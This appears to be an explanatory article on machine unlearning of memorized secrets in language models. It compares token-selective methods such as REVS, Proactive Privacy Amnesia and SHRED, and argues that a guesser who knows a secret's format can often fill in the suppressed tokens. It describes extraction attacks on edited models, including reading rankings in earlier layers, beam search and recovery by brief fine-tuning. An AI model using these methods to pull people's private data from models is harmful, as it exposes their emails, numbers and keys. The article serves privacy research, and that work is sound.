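# Suppressing a few tokens of a memorized secret: what a guesser who knows the format can still recover

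## Memorized secrets, unlearning and what a guesser knows

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from huge amounts of text, some of which contains email addresses, identity numbers, passwords and access keys. A trained model can reproduce some of these strings exactly. *Machine unlearning* techniques change the model so that it stops doing this, without retraining it from scratch. Some of them target only part of each string. *REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) suppresses two fragments of each secret and leaves the rest alone, because an attacker needs every fragment to have the secret. How much this protects the secret depends on how hard the two missing fragments are to guess, and password researchers have long known how to measure that kind of difficulty.

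### Tokens, probabilities and ranks

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are short words, pieces of longer ones, punctuation or runs of a few digits. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Llama-3-8B, a downloadable model from Meta and one of the two that Ashuach and colleagues edited, has 128,256. Given some text, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The dog barked at the", for example, "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" (Lemley and Cooper, 2026, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*). A separate rule, the decoding procedure, then picks one token and appends it, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the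 output varies from run to run.

The probability of a whole string is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, x_N) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})

If a model gives each correct token of a six-token secret a probability of 0.95 once the earlier ones are in place, it writes the full secret about 74% of the time. Lowering just one of those probabilities to 0.0001 reduces this to roughly once in 13,000 attempts. Suppressing one token is therefore enough to stop the model from writing the secret by itself, which is a large part of the appeal of suppressing only a token or two.

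A token's *rank* is its position when the vocabulary is sorted from most to least probable. Rank 1 is the greedy choice. Suppressing a token means pushing it down this list, say from rank 1 to rank 5,000. Moving it only to rank 2 would achieve little, since anyone who samples repeatedly from the top few candidates will soon see it.

### How a training string ends up in the model

Training adjusts the model's *weights*, its billions of internal numbers, to make the tokens that come next in the training text more probable. This gives the model very lopsided probabilities for some strings, but it doesn't create a file with David Lewis's address in it. Lemley and Cooper compare these probabilities to a loaded die that is still random but lands on 3 in 95% of throws. When one token dominates like this at every step of a string, the model will recite the string.

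Chu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scrub It Out!*, who study models that write code, turn this into a definition. A string counts as memorized if it followed some prefix in the training data and is also the model's most likely continuation of that prefix. They collected 50,000 memorized code samples containing sensitive material from such models. Ashuach and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama-3-8B with sentences from the Pile, a public training corpus. They gave the model the text in front of each email address and let it write 50 tokens greedily. Of 1,631 addresses it reproduced 205 exactly; of 357 phone numbers, none. (The sentences came from a set that another model had already memorized, so the rate for ordinary web text is probably a good deal lower.)

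The best controlled evidence on why models memorize some strings and not others comes from *Hubble*, in which Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch after planting invented biographies in the training data, each between zero and 256 times. Memorization depended on how often a string appeared relative to the size of the corpus, so a password seen once in a small corpus is memorized better than the same password seen once in a large one. The model with 8 billion weights memorized strings at fewer repetitions than the one with 1 billion. Biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while those confined to the last quarter were memorized better than biographies spread over the whole run.

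The repetitions needn't be exact. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes work in which models memorize a string from the combined effect of near-duplicates. It also reports that models memorize predictable text more easily, and that the relation is linear. If this holds for strings as short as an email address, which the survey doesn't establish, the secrets that models memorize most easily are also the easiest for a stranger to guess.

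### Unlearning after training

The obvious way to make a model forget a string is to delete the string from the training data and train again. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this retraining as the reference point for other methods. *Exact* unlearning requires the modified weights to follow the same probability distribution as weights trained from scratch on the remaining data. Agreement between the two models on a list of test prompts isn't enough. *Approximate* unlearning relaxes this requirement.

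Hardly anyone retrains a model for a single deletion request, because it takes too much computing. Chu and colleagues cite 900 to 1,800 days on one A100, a data-centre chip, against about 0.001 days (a minute and a half) for unlearning. Requests also keep arriving, because European data protection law lets people ask for their personal data to be erased. Guidance from the French regulator, CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, treats disproportionate cost and complexity as relevant. According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, the regulator accepts periodic retraining that handles many requests at once, and robust filters on the model's output where even that would be disproportionate.

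Most unlearning methods therefore start from the trained model and nudge it. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, they look for weights that make this sum small:

J = λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r + γΩ

L_f is a removal loss, which falls as the model gets worse at producing the unwanted text. L_r measures how badly the model does on text it should keep, and Ω measures how far the weights have moved from where they started. The other symbols set how much each term counts. The simplest choice of L_f gives *gradient ascent*, which reverses ordinary training on the text to be forgotten. Researchers throughout the field have to balance the first term against the second, because erasing everything the model learned would also remove the secret.

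A model that no longer produces a string may still contain it. Xu and colleagues use the term *behavioral suppression* for blocking an output while the underlying influence may still be recoverable. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested this distinction on invented birth years, blood types, postcodes and insurance numbers. They trained a model to memorize the data, applied five unlearning methods, and then inspected the resulting model's probabilities. An auditor could often still read information from these probabilities that the model no longer gave when asked. The study targeted complete answers rather than chosen fragments. Suppressing only a fragment adds another problem, because the method deliberately leaves the other fragments in place.

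### Two invented secrets

Ashuach and colleagues illustrate their method with an address that belongs to nobody: lewis.david@email.com. A model that has memorized it will produce it after the prompt "Contact David Lewis at", and perhaps after others, such as "David's email is:". The address splits into six tokens:

le | wis | .d | avid | @email | .com

REVS (Rank Editing in the Vocabulary Space) targets "wis" and "avid", which it selects with a rule that favours rare tokens. It leaves the tokens "le", ".d", "@email" and ".com" in place.

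Access keys provide a contrast. Suppose a fictional company, Acme, issues keys that begin with "acme_", continue with 30 random letters and digits, and end with six characters that a public formula computes from the random part. One such key might start with acme_r7KpQ2vXt9LmZ4cWb8NhY3sJd6GfT1. This design follows the access keys of GitHub, the code-hosting company, which calls them "tokens", though they are unrelated to a language model's tokens. The prefix is public and the same for every key of a given type, so automatic scanners can spot leaked keys. The last six characters are a *checksum*, which lets a scanner reject a lookalike string without contacting the company.

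Only the body is secret. Each of its 30 characters is equally likely to be any of 62, so there are 62³⁰, or about 6 × 10⁵³, possible bodies. GitHub expresses this as 178 *bits*, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. There is no such figure for lewis.david@email.com, because nobody drew its 21 characters at random.

### What the guesser knows, sees and can check

The attacker here is a *guesser*, a procedure that tries candidate secrets in order from most to least probable. How well it does depends on the information it has.

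An attacker nearly always knows some facts about the person. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, vary how much the attacker knows. The weakest attacker has only a name, others have a few demographic facts or a short summary of the person's circumstances, and the strongest has the person's complete training record with the private details blanked out. Even a little context raised the success rate substantially. Wei and colleagues saw the same pattern in their planted biographies. With the fullest context, attacks on the larger model were close to 100% accurate for biographies that had appeared just 16 times, but accuracy was much lower when the attacker had only the name.

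The guesser also knows what secrets of a given kind look like. For example, an employer's addresses usually share a domain and a pattern, and Acme keys start with "acme_". This knowledge of a secret's likely form and content, which the guesser has before consulting the model, is its *structural prior*. The model has a similar prior. Furukawa and Oprea point out that common dates and places get high probability whoever the question is about, and can even outrank the value the model memorized. When Chu and colleagues tested five code models on code that none of them had seen in training, the models still predicted between 41% and 54% of the tokens correctly. So a correct guess is not by itself evidence of memorization, and even perfect unlearning wouldn't make a secret unguessable. A model retrained without David Lewis's address could still propose lewis.david@email.com when asked for likely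 addresses, because it would have learned from other people's addresses how they are formed from names.

A guesser's access to the model also affects what they can recover. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls an attacker *white-box* if they have full knowledge of the system, *black-box* if they can do little more than send queries and read the results, and *gray-box* if they fall in between. For secrets in language models, what a query returns matters a lot. Some services return only text. Others also return the probabilities of the next token, which let the guesser compare candidates without waiting for the model to write one. Anyone who downloads a model such as Llama-3-8B normally has white-box access and doesn't face the output filters that a company may put around its own chatbot.

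Finally, the guesser's success depends on whether it can check its guesses. Sometimes a staff directory or a reply from the owner will confirm an address. A checksum immediately reveals a mistyped Acme key, but only Acme's servers can confirm that a key is live. There may be no convenient test for an identity number, which makes a list with the right answer in fortieth place much less useful. When a test exists, its price and speed determine how many candidates the guesser can try, which password research calls the *guess budget*.

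### Is a secret with a hole in it still a secret?

An email address with one wrong syllable doesn't work, and neither does a key with one wrong character, so Ashuach and colleagues conclude that "unlearning every token is unnecessary". Suppressing more tokens than necessary can also make the model worse, because it may need those tokens elsewhere. For example, it may become reluctant to write ".com". Chu and colleagues similarly object that forgetting whole passages of code to remove one key harms the code around it.

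Suppressing a few tokens may not be enough, because the product of probabilities only describes a model writing the secret by itself. A guesser can take the surviving tokens and fill in the missing ones from another source. In the running example, that source could be the prompt, which contains both "Lewis" and "David", the names that end in the missing tokens "wis" and "avid". Ashuach and colleagues already accept this principle for parts of some secrets. They leave "https" and "www" out of their targets in web addresses because anybody could infer them. A guesser may also be able to infer the tokens they do target.

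How often knowing the owner's name helps someone guess an address has to be measured, and a tidy invented address makes it seem more common than it is. People use nicknames, initials, birth years and private jokes. One of the partly blanked-out real addresses that Ashuach and colleagues print begins with a word that appears nowhere in its owner's name, so knowing the name would be little help in guessing it.

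Knowing the name doesn't help someone guess the Acme key, so the protection depends on which characters are suppressed and how many. Suppressing the prefix would protect nothing, because a guesser who knows the format can fill it in. The whole key had 6 × 10⁵³ possibilities. Suppressing eight characters in the random body leaves about 218 trillion, and suppressing four leaves 14.8 million. Even 14.8 million is far too many to try by hand against a service that locks after ten failures, but it is not many for a computer that can test each one quickly.

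## How unlearning methods choose and suppress a few tokens

To suppress part of a secret, a method must choose which tokens to target and make them improbable without harming the rest of the model. REVS targets the two rarest tokens in the secret. Proactive Privacy Amnesia targets the one token that most helps the model continue the string. Later methods try to separate words that carry information from those that serve only a grammatical role. These rules often pick different tokens, and only one comes close to measuring how hard a missing token would be for a stranger to guess.

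### How REVS edits a model

Llama-3-8B processes text in 32 layers. Each layer in turn adds to a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text so far. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table, the *unembedding matrix* U, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

REVS changes one component of these layers, the multilayer perceptron, whose contribution is a weighted sum:

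h = a₁n₁ + a₂n₂ + a₃n₃ + …

Ashuach and colleagues call each n a *neuron*. A neuron is a column of 4,096 weights that stays the same for every prompt, while its multiplier a, the *activation*, depends on the text. Multiplying the neuron by U shows which tokens it promotes. For a neuron that contributes to David Lewis's address, "wis" may be among the most strongly promoted tokens.

To suppress "wis", REVS starts from the text that leads up to it, calculates how high the token ranks in each layer's contribution, and selects the layers where it ranks high. In each selected layer, it takes the 1,000 neurons with the strongest activations and edits them one by one, beginning with those that promote "wis" the most. It stops when the token's rank in that layer has fallen to around 750 or when it has edited the maximum number of neurons, which is 45 per layer for email addresses. On addresses memorized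 by GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, choosing neurons by both criteria scored 75.2 out of 100 on a measure that rewards forgetting and penalizes collateral damage, compared with 68.8 for choosing by activation alone and 22.4 for choosing only by how much they promote the token.

Editing a single neuron takes four steps:

1. Multiply the neuron by U to get its 128,256 token scores.
2. Replace the score of "wis" with a low one, initially −10.
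3. Convert the edited scores back into 4,096 numbers, which become the new neuron.
4. Check where "wis" now ranks, adjust the replacement score and repeat until the rank is within 5,000 places of 105,000.

The third step can only be approximate, because almost no list of 128,256 scores corresponds exactly to a neuron with 4,096 numbers. REVS uses the *pseudoinverse* of U to find the closest match. The approximation partly undoes the change, so the method has to repeat the process.

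This method is gentler than deleting the neuron. When Ashuach and colleagues set five neurons to zero, the model could no longer reproduce any of the secrets it was meant to retain. But even a careful edit takes effect whenever the neuron is active, including on text unrelated to David Lewis.

### Why two tokens, and which two

The full-sequence argument for suppressing only two tokens is that an attacker needs the whole string. Ashuach and colleagues suppress the two rarest tokens in each secret, however long it is.

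They estimate rarity from a token's ID, its number in the vocabulary. Tokenizers of this kind build their vocabulary by merging the most frequent fragments first, so a high ID usually means a rare token. The IDs in the running example are:

| le | wis | .d | avid | @email | .com |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 273 | 49,143 | 962 | 15,567 | 72,876 | 916 |

The rarest token by this measure is "@email", but the researchers exclude the domain from the targets, so REVS selects the next rarest, "wis" and "avid". They also exclude "https" in web addresses and the hyphens in social security numbers (the nine-digit US identity numbers). REVS selects the rarest of the remaining tokens.

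To test the rule, they tried other ways of picking two tokens from the addresses GPT-J had memorized. Efficacy, their measure of forgetting, was 96.1 for the rarest tokens, 89 for random ones, 86.8 for the first two and 67.7 for the most frequent. The choices with higher efficacy also did less damage. The model could still write 61.8% of the other addresses after the rarest tokens were suppressed, compared with 47.2% after the most frequent were. This makes sense if the model needs common tokens in many places, which would make them harder to suppress.

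The experiment supports rarity as a guide to which tokens a model can forget easily, though random choice came fairly close. It doesn't test the full-sequence argument, because it varies which two tokens REVS suppresses but not how many, and the rival methods in the main experiments target the same tokens as REVS. Efficacy also doesn't depend on what an outsider could guess.

### Efficacy@k and the main results

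Efficacy starts from the token's rank r after unlearning:

Score@k = r / k if r is less than k, and 1 otherwise

Efficacy@k = the highest Score@k among the suppressed tokens

With k = 100, a token at rank 40 scores 0.4, and any token outside the top 100 scores 1. Suppose "wis" falls to rank 5,000 while "avid" falls only to rank 2. The two tokens score 1 and 0.02, and the address takes the higher score, 1, so "avid" has no effect on it. Taking the maximum follows from the full-sequence argument, since an attacker who can't guess "wis" doesn't have the address even if "avid" is obvious.

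Ashuach and colleagues report the following results for Llama-3-8B, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Secret | Efficacy@100 | Specificity | Extraction resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented social security numbers | 98.88 | 82.17 | 99.27 |
| Email addresses | 59.65 | 65.70 | 71.95 |
| Web addresses | 78.22 | 30.94 | 82.80 |

The near-perfect result is for secrets that the researchers planted by training the model further on sentences containing made-up numbers. Each number appeared in five different sentences. REVS used one of them for the edit, but the edit also worked when the researchers prompted the model with the other four, with efficacy still at 89.67.

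Email addresses that Llama memorized in its original training were harder to suppress. Its average efficacy of 59.65 could mean that about 60% of the addresses had at least one token outside the top 100 and the others hardly changed, or that the harder-to-guess token typically ended up around rank 60. These outcomes are very different for someone who can try 60 candidates. GPT-J reached 97.22 on its own set of memorized addresses, so email addresses don't always score low. Stronger edits can also raise Llama's efficacy to 100, but they reduce specificity.

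*Specificity* is the share of other memorized secrets that the model can still write exactly. After unlearning 50 email addresses, the model could no longer write about a third of the other email addresses exactly. After it unlearned 50 web addresses, the loss was more than two thirds. The researchers use these losses as a stand-in for harm to similar text. Scores on broader tests barely changed. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, moved by less than half a point. The largest drop was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 47.83 to 44.20 after the model had unlearned the social security numbers. The researchers suspect that this is because the targets were digits, and they list numeric secrets among the areas that need more work.

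Extraction resistance measures how well a model withstands attackers who can look inside it. One attack reads the ranking of tokens at every layer, because a token that ranks low at the final layer may still rank high earlier on. Another looks for tokens whose scores change sharply from one layer to the next, and a third repeats the first attack after inserting random characters into the prompt. The researchers take the worst layer for each attack and combine the three results with a harmonic mean. This average slightly overstates REVS's resistance, because the attack based on changes between layers hardly works on any model. Even the unedited Llama scored 91.15 against it on email addresses. REVS scored 59.65 and 71.47 against the other two attacks.

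### One token and a false memory

In *Proactive Privacy Amnesia for Large Language Models*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suppress a single token of each phone number or street address. They choose the token differently, by looking for the point at which the model identifies which string it is writing.

Let H_k be the model's surprise at the k-th token, measured as cross-entropy: close to zero if the model was confident of the token and large if it wasn't. The *memorization factor* is the proportion by which surprise falls at the next token:

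D_k = (H_k − H_{k+1}) / H_k

Suppose that the surprise at three successive digits of a phone number is 2.0, 1.9 and 0.1. The factor is 0.05 for the first digit and about 0.95 for the second. The model is unsure of the first two digits but almost certain of the third, so the running total of surprise, H₁ + H₂ + … + H_k, climbs steeply through the second digit and then flattens. A large factor marks the digit after which the total flattens.

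The method then applies gradient ascent to the chosen token, which makes it less probable. Finally, it trains the model on a made-up phone number or address for the same person. Kuo and colleagues call this step *memory implanting*, and it is meant to repair the damage that gradient ascent does to the model.

They tested the method on LLaMA2-7b, an earlier Meta model, after training it further on emails from the energy company Enron. They tried to extract the phone numbers of 468 people and the street addresses of 790, using rephrased questions, fixed templates and specially trained prompts. Averaged across these attacks, the exact-match score for phone numbers fell from 66.7 to 0. The scores are summed over people, so 66.7 is equivalent to recovering about 67 of the 468 numbers, not 67% of them. The risk score for addresses gives partial credit: 0.3 each for the street, the house number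 and the postcode, and almost nothing for the country. It fell from 60.8 to 7.3.

On the test that gave the second result, the original LLaMA2-7b scored 16.0 before its extra training on the Enron emails, more than twice the treated model's score. Some of that score presumably comes from guessing, since a model can get the region or city right without having memorized anyone's address. LLaMA2's original training data may also have included some of the emails. The implanted addresses probably explain why the treated model did worse than guessing.

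The choice of token made a large difference. When Kuo and colleagues always suppressed the first token of the phone number, the exact-match score was 24.6 instead of 0. Suppressing the second token lowered it to 2.0, and the third to 0.8. In a number that begins with an area code in brackets, the first token may be only the bracket, which would explain the poor result. For addresses, always suppressing the third token protected better than using the memorization factor, with a risk of 4.4, but it harmed the model more.

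They also varied the number of suppressed tokens in street addresses from 1 to 25. Suppressing more than one token reduced the risk further, but suppressing too many made the model noticeably worse. In a separate test, they also suppressed the tokens that followed the key token. This lowered the risk only from 4.7 to 4.4, while GPT-4o's grade for the quality of the model's emails dropped from 3.6 to 2.9 out of 10.

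Proactive Privacy Amnesia needs both of its parts, forgetting one token of each phone number and implanting a false number. Forgetting the token alone brought the exact-match score to zero, but it ruined the model. Its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 16.2 to 297.8. Training on false numbers alone left the exact-match score at 20.2. The full method changes more than a single token because the model learns an entire substitute number, which weakens it as evidence for the full-sequence argument.

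In one of two further tests, the attacker already knew the phone number up to and including the suppressed token and put those digits in the prompt. The exact-match score rose from 0 to 9.8, so the model could still complete some people's numbers once the prompt included the suppressed token. Applying gradient ascent to the whole number reduced the score to 1.8, but the resulting model could barely write an email.

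The other test measured *exposure*, which compares the true number's rank with those of all the other numbers that could have taken its place. Exposure is usually defined as the number of bits by which the true number's rank improves on last place, and random ranks average about 1.44 bits. Before treatment, Kuo and colleagues measured 1.57 bits, close to chance, for ten phone numbers that the attacks couldn't extract. They measured 0.05 bits for ten numbers that their method had suppressed. Ten numbers is a small sample, but taken at face value, this result puts the suppressed numbers very near the bottom of the list. A number that the model had never seen wouldn't usually rank that low, so an unusually low rank can also be a clue.

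### Separating information from scaffolding

REVS and Proactive Privacy Amnesia deal with short strings. Methods for longer texts also have to choose which tokens to suppress, because a sentence that reveals where somebody was born contains common words like "was", "born" and "in".

*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) presents Targeted Information Forgetting, a method in which a second model sorts the words into *unwanted* and *general* ones. The paper tests two ways of sorting them. The first gives ChatGPT a question and its answer, and asks which words in the answer are needed to answer the question. Its choices were fairly stable, as the word lists from three runs overlapped by 87% to 91%. The second hides one word at a time from DistilBERT, a small model trained to fill in blanks. A word is general if DistilBERT's best guess matches it, and unwanted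 otherwise. ChatGPT's labels led to better unlearning, but getting them means sending the private text to another model.

In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) choose tokens without a second model. They rank the tokens by the probability the memorizing model gives them and suppress the lowest half. They reason that punctuation and stock phrases appear throughout the training corpus, whereas a name or a date appears in only a few documents, so even a model that has memorized the text should give the name a slightly lower probability. The ranking matters more than the absolute values, since every token in a thoroughly memorized text has a high probability. SHRED leaves the first few tokens alone, because a low probability there only reflects a lack of context. At the remaining positions outside the suppressed half, it trains the model to keep its original predictions.

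In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) learn which tokens to suppress during unlearning. They treat a token as specific to the material to be forgotten if the model can suppress it without getting worse at the text it should retain, and as *structural* otherwise. Testing every token separately would require a new optimization each time, so they train a simple scorer that takes the model's internal representation of each token as input. They alternate between updating the scorer and the model, with a fixed budget for the share of tokens to suppress.

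They compared the resulting scores with the labels Zhou and colleagues had produced, measuring how often a token labelled as unwanted scored higher than one labelled as general. Random scoring would give 50%. The learned scores reached 75%, rules based on the model's uncertainty or on picking out nouns reached about 67% or 68%, and a rule that favours tokens the model is already confident about reached only 33%. These percentages measure agreement with another model's classification of which words matter, so they don't establish which tokens make a secret hard to guess.

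### What selectivity buys

The argument for leaving some tokens alone is that suppressing them harms the model and would achieve little, because a model that had never seen the secret would predict them anyway. If such a model gives ".com" a probability of 0.9 after "@email", an attacker who learns that the next token is ".com" gains only about 0.15 bits. And if the aim of unlearning is to match a model retrained without the secret, ".com" should stay probable.

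Evidence for the first part comes mostly from TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Zhou and colleagues used negative preference optimization, a common alternative to gradient ascent, to make LLaMA-2 7B forget 5% of the authors. When the method targeted whole answers, the model's score on everything else fell from 0.76 to 0.11. Targeting just the words ChatGPT had picked out raised this only to 0.21, because the model still forgot the general words, which were not targeted. Two further changes raised it to 0.67, with the model forgetting the targeted material equally well. One trains the model on the general words so that it retains them. The other directly lowers the scores the model assigns to the unwanted words, whereas the older method could also make those words less probable by raising the scores of every other word.

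So targeting fewer tokens isn't enough to protect the others, and Yüce and colleagues find much the same. They gave an unlearning method the "correct" token labels and measured how much the model forgot minus how much else it lost. Ordinary gradient ascent scored 39.5 out of 100, while a version that eases off once a token has become improbable scored 86.2. That version scored only 41.5 when it treated all tokens alike, so the labels more than doubled the score under the better training objective.

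The advantage of selective methods is sometimes smaller. On a larger model, the learned scores achieved 91.7, while RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representations without choosing tokens, achieved 85.9. Kuo and colleagues found almost no benefit from selectivity for phone numbers. When they applied gradient ascent to the whole number and then used memory implanting, perplexity was 16.3 and the risk was 0.2, compared with 16.0 and 0 for a single token. The benefit was clearer for street addresses, where perplexity was 33.6 for the whole address and 19.5 for one token. This fits the idea that selectivity matters most when a secret contains ordinary words.

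A method can also suppress too few tokens. Hu and colleagues varied the share of tokens that SHRED suppresses from 10% to 100%. At 10% the model kept most of its abilities but forgot little. The best compromise was between 50% and 75%, and suppressing every token was worse. With the share set at 50%, SHRED worked well on biographies planted in one of the Hubble models. The similarity between the model's continuations and the originals fell from 1.000 to 0.113, compared with 0.119 for a model trained without the biographies, and general knowledge didn't suffer. SHRED did more damage on news articles, where the model's knowledge of articles it should have kept fell from 0.552 to 0.389.

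These experiments concern sentences and documents, where one fact can be spread over many tokens and a paraphrase can still reveal it. An email address has to be exactly right, so suppressing a small share of its tokens might protect it more than suppressing a small share of a biography would, provided an attacker can't fill in the suppressed tokens.

### Rare, influential or hard to guess

The selection rules measure different things:

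| Method | Tokens it suppresses | What the rule measures |
|---|---|---|
| REVS | The two with the highest IDs, after exclusions | Rarity in text generally |
| Proactive Privacy Amnesia | The one followed by the largest fall in surprise | Influence on the next token |
| Targeted Information Forgetting, with ChatGPT | Words that answer the question | Relevance, in ChatGPT's judgement |
| Targeted Information Forgetting, with DistilBERT | Words that DistilBERT fails to fill in | Unpredictability to an outsider |
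| SHRED | The half with the lowest probability | Uncertainty of the model that memorized the text |
| Learned token importance | Those the model can lose without harm to other text | Conflict with what the model should keep |

A token can have one of these properties without the others. "wis" is rare, but it can be guessed from the owner's name. An influential token can also be easy to guess. In one of the street addresses that Kuo and colleagues use as an illustration, the token with the highest memorization factor is "Su", the beginning of "Suite". The next token is much easier for the model to predict after "Su", but this would be true in any address with a suite number, because "ite" nearly always follows. A person could also easily fill in the missing "Su".

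The opposite case is more worrying. Suppose David's address is lewis.david83@email.com. Two-digit numbers are common in text, so a rule that favours rare tokens would probably pass over "83" and pick "wis" and "avid" as before. "83" also has little influence on what follows, since "@email" would come next in any case. But "83" is the only part before the @ that his name doesn't give away. The method would suppress two fragments that anyone who knows his name could fill in, and the model could still supply "83".

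Choosing tokens by rarity works better when people pick unusual words. If David had called himself quokka.biscuit, the rarest tokens would also be hard to work out from his name. But the rule doesn't distinguish this case from one where the rarest tokens are easy to work out from the name.

DistilBERT's rule comes closest to the right test, because it uses a model that is unlikely to have memorized the secret to fill the gap from the surrounding words. But it counts only the model's top guess, so it treats a word ranked second as just as unpredictable as one ranked ten-thousandth. An attacker with ten guesses would find only the second-ranked word. DistilBERT is also a general-purpose model of English that isn't specialized in how a particular employer forms its addresses.

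For the random body of the Acme key, the difficulty of guessing depends only on how many characters are suppressed. Rare tokens tend to be longer, which helps REVS. But tokens in random text are short, and if the two rarest held two characters each, the attacker would have 14.8 million possibilities to try for the four missing characters.

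## What the model still reveals after suppression

After "wis" and "avid" are suppressed, a guesser can still use the surviving tokens to narrow down what fits the gaps. The model may also keep traces of "wis" and "avid", because a token that has dropped to rank 5,000 in the output can still be present in earlier layers. A guesser who could read those traces could recover the missing tokens even if they were hard to guess.

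### What the edited model writes instead

Ashuach and colleagues give ten randomly chosen examples of what Llama-3-8B writes in place of a suppressed email address. Two are stock placeholders, and the other eight are new addresses that each contain part of the owner's name. Of those eight, three keep the original domain, one keeps the employer's domain with a different prefix, and four use another domain.

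The names reveal little, since the owner's name or username appears in the text just before the address. The domains reveal more, because none of the three retained domains appears in the printed excerpts. One belongs to a popular webmail service and would be easy to guess, but the other two belong to organizations that the excerpts don't mention. The model may have learned them from the memorized address or from other documents about the same person. The output gives a guesser a candidate domain, but it doesn't show which of the eight domains are correct.

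Four domains changed even though REVS doesn't target domains. This is probably because once the model writes a wrong token in place of "wis", the text no longer matches the string it memorized, and the later tokens become less likely. So a token that REVS didn't target can be absent from the output and still be in the model. Kuo and colleagues' test with phone numbers fits this explanation, since the model could again complete some people's numbers when the prompt already contained the suppressed token.

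### Leaving tokens out of training

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, studied a cleaner case, in which the model never learns the missing tokens in the first place. Their *goldfish loss* lets the model read the whole text during training but leaves some tokens out of the score that training tries to improve:

L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

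Gᵢ is 0 for a dropped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens kept. The model is therefore never trained to predict the dropped tokens. Because they are omitted during training rather than unlearned afterwards, this setup shows what the remaining tokens reveal without traces of the dropped ones.

Hans and colleagues trained models with about a billion weights on 20 billion tokens of text mixed with 2,000 Wikipedia passages, each repeated 50 times. They then gave the models the start of each passage and compared the continuation with the original. When training had dropped every third token, 1,999 of the 2,000 continuations contained an error, and the first error was at a dropped token 94.1% of the time. When training had dropped only every 128th token, that share was 51.1%.

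The same tokens have to be missing from every copy of a passage, or the model learns from one copy what another leaves out. Hans and colleagues therefore base the decision to drop a token on the 13 tokens before it. This works for a news article that appears on many websites, but it would probably work badly for a six-token email address, because at least eight of those 13 tokens would come from the surrounding text. The method would drop different parts of the address in documents that introduce it differently, and the model could learn all six tokens.

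The researchers also tried a stronger attack, a *beam search*, which keeps the 30 most probable partial texts at each step instead of only one. It can keep several candidates for a dropped token and compare how fluently the text continues from each. This can work because the dropped token was still part of the input when the model learned to predict the tokens after it, so the right candidate makes the memorized continuation probable again. With every third token dropped, the search still failed to extract the passages. With fewer tokens dropped, it did better than greedy decoding, and its advantage grew as dropped tokens became rarer. The attacker needs the opening of the passage and control over how the model generates text, both of which the owner of a downloaded model might have.

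A long passage with every third token missing has so many gaps that 30 candidates soon can't cover the possible ways to fill them. A six-token secret has only two gaps, so the beam search's failure on long passages is weak evidence that a short secret would be safe.

Surviving tokens can also reveal that a text was in the training data. When the model was trained with every third token dropped, an attack based on how well each passage compresses identified 69.5% of the training passages while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others. With ordinary training, it identified 99.75%.

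### From 256 tokens to six

Hans and colleagues explain the protection with a simple calculation. Suppose the model gives each memorized token a probability p and each dropped token a probability q, which reflects only what it can work out from the context. If a third of the tokens are missing, the chance of regenerating n tokens perfectly is

p^(2n/3) × q^(n/3)

With p = 0.999 and q = 0.95, the model reproduces a 256-token passage exactly 1.06% of the time, compared with 77.40% after ordinary training. For a 16-token passage, the figures are 75.26% and 98.41%. The dropped tokens are equally predictable in both passages. The long one is safer only because it has about 85 of them, each adding a small chance of error.

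REVS suppresses two tokens of lewis.david@email.com, which is a third of six, so the same reasoning gives p⁴q². The result depends almost entirely on q:

| Probability q of each missing token | Chance of the whole secret per attempt |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% |

Even a 1% chance isn't very reassuring if the guesser can check its answers, since at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. If the missing tokens were two random characters of an Acme key, q would be 1/62 and the chance would be about one in 3,900.

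Surviving tokens can raise q. Someone who knows only David Lewis's name and employer has to consider david.lewis, dlewis, david_l and many other forms. The surviving tokens "le" and ".d" show that the surname comes first and that a dot separates it from the given name, which makes the suppressed tokens "wis" and "avid" close to certain. If the secret is a random key, the surviving characters don't change q.

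After unlearning, the edited model alone may be much worse at filling the gap than q suggests, because REVS can push "wis" far below the probability that an ordinary model would give it. But another language model, or a person with a staff list, can still supply the missing tokens with probability q, so suppressing them below that level adds little protection. q is the right figure only if the edited model has no usable traces of the suppressed tokens.

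### Bringing suppressed details back

A model that has undergone unlearning did once learn the missing tokens, and a little further training can sometimes restore them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, measured how easily this happens. They trained LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on news articles and on personal details from the Enron emails. They then tested 19 unlearning methods, each applied to a fifth of the details, and tried to recover that fifth in three ways: by asking directly, by adding a few worked examples to the prompt, and by fine-tuning the model on 50 examples before asking. These are some of the recovery rates, in per cent:

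| Model | Direct question | Examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.53 | 29.94 | 60.60 |
| Trained without the emails | 0.02 | 4.95 | 13.14 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.49 | 0.49 | 54.27 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.49 | 0.24 | 56.83 |
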